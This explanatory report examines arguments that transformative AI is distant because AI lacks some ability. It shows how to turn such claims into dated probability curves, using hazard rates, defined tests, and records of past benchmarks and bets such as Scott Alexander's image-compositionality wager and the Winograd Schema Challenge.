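# Estimating the odds that something AI lacks will be added by a given date

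## What an argument from a missing ability claims, and the probability it needs

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will transform the economy often depend on an ability that people have and current AI systems lack. The forecaster argues that AI cannot transform much without this ability and concludes that the transformation is some way off. A popular candidate in 2025 and 2026 was continual learning, which means lasting improvement from new experience after a system has gone into use, without a full retraining. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not learn in this way. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers called weights, then freeze the weights and release the model. Whatever a user teaches the model during a session is lost when the session ends, unless other software saves it.

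An ability that current AI systems lack, or have only weakly, is a deficit. A deficit closes when the best available systems no longer have it, under a stated test and threshold. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. With these terms the argument takes four lines:

1. Current AI systems lack ability X.
2. Transformative AI cannot arrive without X.
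3. Nobody will add X to AI systems by date T.
4. Therefore, transformative AI will not arrive by date T.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Suppose transformative AI arrived before T. It would have X, by line 2. Today's systems do not have X, so somebody would have added it before T, which line 3 rules out.

Line 2, the necessity premise, and line 3, the non-addability premise, need different kinds of support. The necessity premise concerns what transformative AI requires, whenever it comes. The non-addability premise is a forecast of what a large, well-funded field will fail to do by T, so its plausibility depends on T. Someone could be nearly certain that no AI will learn on the job by next March but very much doubt that this will still be true in 2045. The premise needs a date and a probability because "not soon" could describe either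 forecast.

People can agree on the first two lines of the argument and still disagree on the third. In a January 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (building a plan out of nested smaller plans) among the things AI still lacked. He then said artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks), was "probably three to five years away". The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* accepts much the same list but argues that the date doesn't fit it, since researchers have worked on these problems for decades. Its author suggests asking people to forecast each gap separately, and guesses that most would then give later dates for AGI. That guess may be right, but the length of the list can't show that it is. Hassabis and his critic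 disagree about how fast AI will gain the missing abilities.

### Who names which ability

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, gave an unusually complete version of the argument in June 2025 (Patel, 2025). The missing ability he named was continual learning. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He was "bearish on transformative AI in the next few years" because he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into models of this kind. He would take an even bet that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human, for any white-collar work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

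In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. Later in November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still said that the models lack basic learning capabilities, and that GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but cannot be his video editor. He has given up the non-addability premise for dates around 2030. He now thinks AI will soon match the best humans at AI research and will then fit several years of progress into one. Eleven months earlier, he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover the missing algorithm. His new view rests on a forecast about AI research, and no system has yet shown the learning he asked for.

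Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) had no continual learning, could not use computers properly and were "not multimodal enough", meaning too weak with inputs other than text (Fortune, 2025). He said fixing all this would take "about a decade". He was estimating the time needed to get agents that work, and his listeners extended the estimate to transformative AI. Within months he had changed his mind about part of the list. He judged that programming agents had become reliable since December 2025, though they still needed human direction and judgement, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. By October 2026 he was describing a few professionals who feel "the vertigo of the curve going vertical" (Business Today, *Only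 5,000 people have access to AI agents*). Neither comment is about continual learning, so it would be a stretch to read them as withdrawing his estimate of a decade for that item.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that language models lack a model of the world, an internal picture from which a system could predict the effects of its actions. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left Meta, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He still holds this view in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), which quotes him calling them "not a viable path" to it. His claim covers only one way of building AI, gives no date, and leaves open how soon somebody will succeed in another way.

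In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for systems that build and reason about lasting cognitive models of a changing world. He put 90% on the field needing a paradigm shift to reach AGI, and 80% on its needing to include symbol manipulation, the explicit handling of propositions and rules. Both probabilities are for the necessity premise, which concerns what AGI requires. On timing, he only offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no AGI by 2029, and Musk did not accept. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. That is consistent with his earlier position but doesn't show whether he would still say 90%.

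Of these four, only Patel gave a probability and a date for closing a named deficit. The best-known reply is no more precise. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning, like certain earlier problems, was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports this remark and a prediction by his colleague Sholto Douglas that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late November 2026 Patel did not think this had happened, but Douglas might disagree, since nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as satisfying.

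Other critics dispute different parts of the argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the necessity premise because he thinks language models at about their current level would have a transformational impact even if they never learned continually. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton is skeptical of language models, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he also calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new, "totally curable". Curing it would not by itself produce a system that learns on the job. Still, someone can think current AI is badly incomplete and also expect a major gap to close fairly soon.

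If AI gains a missing ability, that also doesn't prove that transformative AI is near. It only removes one argument for delay. In December 2025, Patel expected that the companies would have made significant progress on continual learning by 2030, and that he would then be naming other abilities that AGI needs.

### Four ways a deficit can close

LeCun's remark is about scaling, which means training or running the same kind of system with more compute, data or parameters (weights). Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) makes the case for this route before arguing against it. On this view, more training will remove the remaining deficits, as it removed many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing. A model might not even need to change its weights. If six months of work could fit into the context window, the text that a model can take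 into account at once, learning within a session might be enough. Patel doubts this because training of this sort works best where a system can rehearse the same task thousands of times, and nobody can replay a court case or the founding of a company.

A second route, scaffolding, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds software around the model, such as tools, memory files, search or repeated attempts. Most of what passes for continual learning today is scaffolding. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes how developers collect large stores of text files and insert the relevant ones into the model's context at the right moment. The results are uneven, and the author complains that Claude's memory system will end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

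Modest research covers incremental engineering plus at most one advance about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Developers trained these language models to work through a question at length before answering, by rewarding correct answers to mathematical and programming problems. Modest research can take years. Patel counted about two years from the launch of GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, for an idea that looks simple in hindsight. Karpathy has said that continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away, which would be more than modest research if each paper were an advance as large as the first reasoning models.

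A paradigm shift goes beyond these three routes. It is an advance as large as deep learning or the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Marcus would also apply the term to much smaller changes, such as making a language model one component of a larger system with a readable and writable memory for propositions. In this report's terms, such a system could be scaffolding or modest research, depending on how engineers built it. His 90% therefore does not mean a 90% chance that AI needs something on the scale of the transformer.

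The non-addability premise is true only if every route to adding the ability fails by date T. Someone who has shown that scaling will not supply the ability still has to rule out the other three routes.

### Reference classes, base rates and hazard rates

Suppose a pothole opens outside a woman's house, and she wants to know how likely the council is to fill it within four weeks. She could study the hole, but she could also look up what happened to the potholes her neighbours reported last year. Those past cases are her reference class, the set of cases she compares the new one to. The share that the council filled within four weeks is the base rate.

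The hazard rate is the chance that a case still open will close in a given unit of time. Suppose the class has 100 potholes and crews fill 20% of the open ones each week. After one week 80 remain, after two 64, after three about 51, and after four about 41. The base rate for four weeks is therefore about 59%, and the base rate for two weeks or ten can be calculated from the same weekly hazard rate.

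She could go wrong in two ways. If her house is on a back lane and most of last year's potholes were on main roads, she has chosen a poor reference class. The hazard rate may also change. Crews tend to do the easy jobs first, so a hole that has lasted three months is probably hard to fix, and less likely to be repaired in any given week than a new one. But the council may hire a second crew, which would make repair more likely. The rate at which AI deficits close could also fall or rise. The remaining ones may be the hard ones, but money, researchers and perhaps AI systems that do research may raise the rate.

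### The curve

What the argument needs, then, is a curve: for each future year, the probability that X has closed by then. Call it F. If *h*₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, *h*₂ in the second and so on, then the probability that X has closed by the end of year *n* is

F(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

and the probability of the non-addability premise for that date is 1 − F(*n*). The curve never falls, since closing is an event that either has or has not happened by a given year. It may level off below 100%, if there is some chance that nobody ever adds X.

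Patel's even bet on 2032 is one point on such a curve. In a reply to his essay, an *AI 2027* scenario co-author gave even odds by the end of 2028. If we assume for simplicity that the hazard rate stays constant from June 2025, each of these points determines a whole curve.

| Chance that AI learns on the job by the middle of | Even odds by 2032 (Patel) | Even odds by end of 2028 (the reply) |
|---|---|---|
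| 2028 | 26% | 45% |
| 2030 | 39% | 63% |
| 2032 | 50% | 75% |
| 2035 | 63% | 86% |

The two curves come from hazard rates of about 9% and 18% a year. The disagreement looks smaller in these numbers than in prose, where one man expects a bottleneck and the other an explosion. Patel's estimate supports the non-addability premise quite well for 2028, at 74%, but only at about 50% for 2032. Neither man believed the rate would be constant, however. The reply assumed that progress would speed up sharply once AI could do the work of AI researchers, and Patel expected the yearly chance of AGI to drop after 2030, when companies can no longer increase training compute so fast.

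Forecasts of this form are also easier to compare and revise. In November 2026 the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, and they agreed that the gap was not huge (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). That same month the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The forecaster Eli Lifland then moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Readers can see what Lifland changed and why, whether or not he was right to move so far.

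A forecaster can build the curve for a particular deficit, and then put it to use, in nine steps:

1. Define the deficit by a test and a threshold, so that people who disagree about AI can agree on whether it has closed.
2. Compile a record of earlier deficits, including those that are still open.
3. Turn that record into hazard rates, and the hazard rates into a first curve.
4. Where somebody has measured the ability over time, extend the trend to the threshold.
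5. Diagnose the cause of the deficit and ask whether scale removes it.
6. Judge whether scaffolding can close the gap while the weights stay as they are.
7. Estimate how much research a fix would take, and how long that much research usually lasts.
8. Merge these estimates into a single curve.
9. Combine the curve with the probability that the ability is necessary at all.

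## Defining the deficit so that its closing can be recognised

To avoid the kind of doubt that hangs over Sholto Douglas's prediction about continual learning, a forecaster has to settle five things before putting a probability on the closing of a deficit:

1. The property: what the system lacks, and what it could do if it had it.
2. The test, including where its questions come from and whether developers can see them in advance.
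3. The threshold, as a score or as a comparison with particular people.
4. The permitted cost and scaffolding: how much money, how many attempts, what software around the model, and how much special training for the test.
5. The judge, and the date of the judgement.

The property is often the hardest to settle. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* proposes memory and continuous learning, notes that ChatGPT already has a form of memory, and concludes "I dunno what's missing, but something is". That may well be true, but nobody can forecast when a gap will close without being able to describe it. Cost and scaffolding are the easiest to forget. The same model can get very different scores with different software around it. A system that needs a hundred attempts and $10,000 to do an office worker's afternoon of work has the ability only in a sense that matters to few employers.

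### Three readings of "AI has no world model"

On a weak reading, this means that AI can't reliably answer written questions about everyday situations, such as where your clothes are if you left them at the dry cleaner's yesterday and haven't been back. Marcus had published lists of such questions that language models got wrong. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried questions from Marcus on a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He estimated a 66% chance that a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors of this kind before 2030, and suggested that it should have to beat a ten-year-old.

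A middle reading is that AI can't tell what is physically possible. In IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, a system watches videos and judges how plausible the events in them are. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, reported that the best models did only slightly better than chance, but they would not have been surprised if ordinary engineering brought a large improvement.

On a strong reading, AI lacks an understanding of the world that holds up in situations nobody has prepared it for. Marcus once offered a bet that could test this. He bet that, given a day of unrestricted access to the then-unreleased GPT-4, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

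| Reading | Test | The deficit has closed when |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 300 unpublished written questions about everyday situations | the model does better than a group of ten-year-olds |
| Middle | Unpublished videos of possible and impossible events | the model does as well as adults who watch the same videos |
| Strong | Two experienced critics search for failures for a day | they find fewer than five mistakes that an ordinary adult would not make |

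The numbers in the table are only suggestions. A complete definition would add, for instance, that the model gets one attempt per question at a cost of at most $10, and that a named evaluation organisation marks the answers on 31 December 2028. Someone could think that the weak deficit has already closed and the strong one will last another decade, so the argument from a missing ability must use the same reading of the deficit in both premises.

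Some people mean that even a system that answered every question correctly would lack a world model, because it would only be looking answers up in an enormous table. Nothing the system did could ever show that this deficit had closed. Alexander imagines alien archaeologists who study a language model that wiped out humanity and conclude that it was only matching patterns. Economic effects depend on what a system does, so it is hard to see why transformative AI would need a property that makes no difference to behaviour. If a critic objects that the lookup table will sooner or later fail on something new, that is a prediction about behaviour, which the strong test can check.

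### The bet on image generators

In June 2022, OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. It drew individual things well but was bad at combining them as the description required. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The missing ability is compositionality, which roughly means understanding or building a whole from its parts. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of these problems. A reader called Vitor blamed them on the lack of "an actual internal world model" and wrote, "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me." A problem is AI-complete if solving it would take general intelligence at about the human level.

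They agreed on a bet, whose terms Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives in full. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts, which asked for:

- a stained glass picture of a woman in a library, carrying on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
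- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct in every detail. The loser would pay $100, and the writer Gwern would judge if the bettors disagreed. They agreed on the test, the threshold, the number of attempts, the judge and the date, but did not say how the results for five prompts would show whether a problem was AI-complete.

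In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory in September 2022. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Another Google model, PARTI, succeeded on two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh picture, one over the limit. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, then showed Imagen's pictures to ten of its raters. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on the llama, since some saw a globe where Alexander saw a bell. None thought the robot looked like a farmer, and Alexander agreed to wait.

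The Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* opened in December 2022, with Surge's Edwin Chen as the judge. The community put the probability of a win by the end of 2023 at 90%. In January 2024, Chen's team judged that DALL-E 3 had got two of the five prompts right. Surge AI still expected a win by 2025 but wondered how well the bet measured image understanding. A forum post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, later scored Google's Imagen 3 at four out of five. After the bet had ended, Alexander gave only three out of five to a set of Imagen 3 pictures from December 2024.

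On the agreed date, GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, got all five right at the first attempt. Gwern accepted the result, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor also conceded, but objected that Alexander had altered the terms and had twice announced a victory without consulting him. Alexander apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

Alexander first judged that the deficit had closed within three months of the bet, while Chen's team judged that it was still open after nineteen. These two verdicts on the same five prompts would lead to very different estimates of how long such deficits usually last. The forecasters on Metaculus may have misjudged how the judge would rule as much as what the models could do.

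Vitor also criticised his own terms. In a comment on Marcus (2022), he wrote that counting only the best of ten pictures made the task too easy. He was right. Suppose a model gets any given picture right 7% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, which gives it slightly better than even odds of managing three prompts out of five. GPT-4o did not need the extra attempts, so this flaw did not affect the result in 2025, but it could easily have done so a year earlier.

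Vitor lost because he had expected image models to keep failing at prompts like these, and they had stopped failing. The bet could not show whether truly solving compositionality is AI-complete, and he had never thought it could. In the same comment, he described the bet as a way to state intuitions in a falsifiable form and make it harder to change the criteria afterwards.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

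Something similar had already happened with a much more carefully designed test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as a test of common sense to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A typical question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and asks what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test includes only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" will be right only half the time. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often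 occur together.

Guessing on Winograd schemas would score 50%, and people should score close to 100%. In a 2016 competition, no system did much better than chance. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. The systems that passed 90% were language models with additional training on similar problems, and the rules did not forbid such training. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) calls the 90.1% "human-like".

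Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped design the challenge. With three co-authors, including Marcus, they concluded that solving it is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". Although they wrote this after a machine had passed the test, others had said the same long before. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Two months later another researcher, Ed Hovy, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system of May 2019.

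The test's designers, then, thought it was a poor guide to the property. Alexander thinks that what people call real understanding is pattern-matching with deeper patterns, so he would disagree with them about the property itself, and no score on the 273 sentences could settle that dispute.

How much a pass should change somebody's mind depends on how often systems without the property would pass as well. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system has common sense. With common sense it would pass 95% of the time, and without it 50% of the time, because special training often works. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises your 20% to

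(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 32%.

If new kinds of question and a ban on special training cut the 50% to 10%, the same pass would bring your estimate to about 70%. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested requiring systems to explain their answers, which would have a similar effect. But *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* points out that this would also make the test harder to write or mark.

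Tests can also understate an ability. Raven's Progressive Matrices are visual puzzles that psychologists use to measure reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given written descriptions of the puzzles instead of images, and then beat most people. The models' main trouble seems to have been with seeing. Anyone who had relied on the images would have recorded a deficit in reasoning, and might then have forecast progress in the wrong ability.

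### Ten abilities and one score

One remedy for the weakness of a single test is to use many. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the range of its cognitive abilities and in how good it is at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. For each ability, it adapts tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, to reward breadth, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

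| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
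| Total | 27% | 57% |

The rows are more useful than the total for judging a particular deficit. The total more than doubled between the two models, while long-term memory storage, the row closest to continual learning, stayed at zero. With equal weights, a system could score 90% and still remember nothing from one day to the next. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, makes a related criticism. The list of abilities comes from a theory that wasn't devised to judge AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights, the adaptation of the tests, the memory conditions and the way of adding up the scores. The audit calls for these choices to be disclosed.

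The memory conditions matter most here. A model with a long context window can appear to remember things during a session, but Khoja and Hiscott do not want to count this as long-term memory because it does not work over weeks or months. The tasks are modest, and include recalling the gist of a story and applying a user's corrections later without a reminder. A system could pass them all and still lack the ability Patel asked for, which is to learn a job as a new employee does.

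Still, a score makes forecasts more precise. Khoja, who worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He has since written that newer models make him more confident. A model needs at least half of the points for every ability to score above 95%, so his forecast implies at least a 50% chance that some model will have at least half of the points for memory storage by the end of 2028.

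### Goalposts and samples

In *My Bet*, Alexander complains of a cycle. A company releases a new AI system. A critic, usually Marcus, finds easy tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same kind does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

Marcus replies that each task was only a sample of the ability. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, written after the 2025 result, he agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. He argued that the five prompts might have entered the training data, since they had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander answered that GPT-4o also succeeds with new prompts about as hard as the original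 five. He had published a harder one that it got wrong.

Marcus has the stronger argument about the property. Suppose a model succeeds with 55% of all prompts of a certain kind. If someone picks five at random, it will get all five right about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%, you would need 59 successes in a row. In 2022 Alexander had claimed only that Imagen's pictures were "some evidence" for what scaling and normal progress can do, and in *Open Thread 242* he granted that Marcus had made useful points about how much confidence five examples justify. He also conceded that fixing a critic's examples doesn't prove the critic wrong. Somebody could stop the primitive chatbot ELIZA from saying hello in the middle of a conversation, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence.

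The complaint about goalposts is fair when applied to forecasts. A critic who predicts that models of a certain kind will keep failing at certain tasks is wrong if they stop failing, whatever broader ability the tasks were meant to sample. Marcus argues that a few successes are only a sample, but the same is true of a few failures. That should have made him more cautious in 2020, when he took the mistakes of GPT-2, a small language model by later standards, as a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

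Both sides could avoid much of this by agreeing on a kind of task in advance and writing new examples on the day of the test. Marcus has partly done this by specifying a property, a way to test for it and a date. He found half a dozen failures of compositionality in GPT-4o in under an hour, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He and Alexander could bet on this if they also agreed on a judge and on how many failures must be found.

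## Compiling a record of earlier deficits

Once a deficit is defined, a forecaster can ask how long similar ones have lasted. Most people answer by thinking of examples, which can badly mislead them. Suppose critics named 100 deficits in 2020, of which 60 closed within three years and 40 are still open. A writer who looks back on AI's surprises will remember the 60 and conclude that deficits always close within three years. Another writer, who collects today's complaints about AI, will find only the 40 and conclude that deficits never close. A forecaster can get the correct rate, 60%, only if someone listed all 100 in 2020, before anyone knew which would close.

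Medical researchers call a group fixed in advance like this a cohort. A hospital that wants to know how long people live after a diagnosis enrols them on the day of the diagnosis, because a sample taken at five-year check-ups would leave out everyone who had already died. Some patients will still be alive when the study ends. Statisticians call these cases censored, because the study shows only the minimum time they survived. A deficit that is still open is also a censored case, and belongs in the record as much as one that has closed.

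Few people have kept such lists for AI. But some groups of deficits come close, because someone published the whole group when the best systems still had those deficits.

### Marcus's fifteen prompts

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of simple sentences that GPT-2 could not sensibly complete. In one, someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In August he and Davis did the same for GPT-3. GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" as the continuation of a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

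In June 2022 Alexander gave nine of the GPT-2 failures and six of the GPT-3 failures to a later version of GPT-3. By his own marking, it passed five to seven of the nine, depending on strictness, and 4.5 of the six. He gave the half point on a prompt about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, because the model at least added that this would not normally be appropriate. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a little over three years after Marcus's first article, and a forum user who tried all fifteen prompts on it judged every answer correct.

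The prompts may have leaked into the training data. Marcus pointed out in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that outsiders can't check, because companies keep this data secret. Alexander had tried a similar new question alongside each prompt to make sure OpenAI had not added the right answers by hand, but by 2023 people had discussed the prompts online for years. Most of what they published paired the prompts with the wrong answers, which is poor material for learning the right ones, and GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded versions. Leakage probably explains at most some of the fifteen passes, but a careful record would note the possibility.

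Davis found a different flaw. Alexander had retested only prompts that an earlier model got wrong, so he could not have noticed if the new model had got worse at others. Retesting only the failures can also exaggerate improvement, because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model that gets each of 30 questions right half the time will fail about 15 of them. If the same model is asked those 15 again, it will pass about seven or eight and seem to have improved a great deal. When Davis went through the whole set of GPT-3 questions with the newer version, he found only a modest gain, with fewer wild answers and some backsliding. Marcus suspected that the 4.5 out of six was a fluke. GPT-4's result is much harder to attribute to chance. A model that got such questions right half the time would pass all 15 about once in 33,000 tries, and one that got them right 80% of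 the time would do so in 3.5% of tries.

Marcus's main reply was that bigger models had fixed some of the failures but none of the types of failure. He and Davis had sorted their GPT-3 examples into types such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects and people. Davis found a new failure on his first attempt. He asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and the answer was nine months. Marcus was clearly right about the types in 2022. Finding out whether he still is would take a test like the day-long search for failures described earlier. The record therefore needs one entry for the failures on the fifteen prompts, which have been fixed, and another for the broader lack of a world model, for which nobody has agreed on a test.

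Even the starting date is open to argument. In one of the six GPT-3 prompts, two girls discuss buying Jack a top. Marcus and Davis took it from the AI researcher Eugene Charniak, who used it in 1972. The later GPT-3 still failed it, with "He has a top. He will like a bottom." GPT-4 passed. This deficit lasted 51 years counting from Charniak's use of the example, but less than three counting from GPT-3's failure. The lack of continual learning could likewise be dated from 1989, when researchers described catastrophic forgetting, or from 2025, when Patel's essay appeared. A forecaster can use either starting point, but has to use the same one for old and new cases.

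### Eleven tasks on which larger models did worse

Marcus chose his own examples, but *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which outsiders chose them, under rules fixed in advance. The contest offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers also ran each entry on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one company's models. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes and none won a higher prize, because none showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

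In one task, the user redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In another, the model has to end a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to answer 3 and "fonder", plausibly because they had learned the usual wording more thoroughly.

Scaling was making these deficits worse, so they were promising candidates for deficits it could never remove. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, which had about five times as much training compute as the largest models in the contest. Performance fell with size and then rose again for the largest model on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on four.

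Recording this as seven closings out of eleven would be a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues dispute three of the six upturns: copying a sentence without correcting its errors, giving a famous quotation a new ending, and answering questions that contain the word "not". The larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on these tasks. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that an upturn does not mean a task is solved, and that even the best model did little better than chance on some tasks.

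GPT-4 gave a clearer result. McKenzie and colleagues received its scores on five tasks. It did well on three of them:

- judging a simple logical inference known as modus tollens (if John has a pet he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet)
- choosing which of two facts would help to answer a question
- solving easy equations after a run of misleading examples

GPT-4's results were mixed on breaking off a repeating pattern and worse than chance on the quotations. OpenAI also reported a perfect score on a sixth task, judging a bet by its odds and ignoring how it turned out. So by the spring of 2023, four of the eleven deficits had closed, two had not, and five had no GPT-4 result. Depending on those five, the share that had closed was between 4/11 and 9/11, or 36% and 82%. The best models of 2026 probably fail at few of the eleven tasks, but this is a guess and doesn't belong in a record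 of results.

Choosing a helpful fact was one of the four tasks on which PaLM kept getting worse. Anyone who extended that curve would have been wrong within months. Wei and colleagues also found that changing the prompt could improve results as much as using a bigger model. When they showed PaLM one worked example and had it write out its reasoning, models of every size became almost perfect at modus tollens.

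### The 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers built to find the limits of language models. In 2022 Suzgun, Scales and colleagues, in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, picked out 23 on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their other rules. They dropped any task with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or answers that a computer could not mark by exact match or multiple choice. Mechanical rules like these are a good way to choose a cohort, because nobody can favour tasks they expect AI to master quickly or slowly. But these rules leave out abilities that are hard to mark automatically, such as running a project, and AI may well take longer to acquire those.

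Suzgun and colleagues listed 23 tasks that models had failed when asked for the answer directly. In the same paper, they asked OpenAI's Codex to write out its reasoning first, and it beat the average human rater on 17 of them. A critic who had tested only direct answers would have recorded 23 missing abilities, most of which the models already had.

By 2025 the best models averaged above 90% across the set. An average can hide a failure, since 95% on 22 tasks and zero on the last averages 91%. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) found that models could solve some of the tasks by shortcuts. It replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one meant to test the same kind of reasoning, and used the harmonic mean, which a very low score on any task drags down. On the new tasks, the best ordinary model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%.

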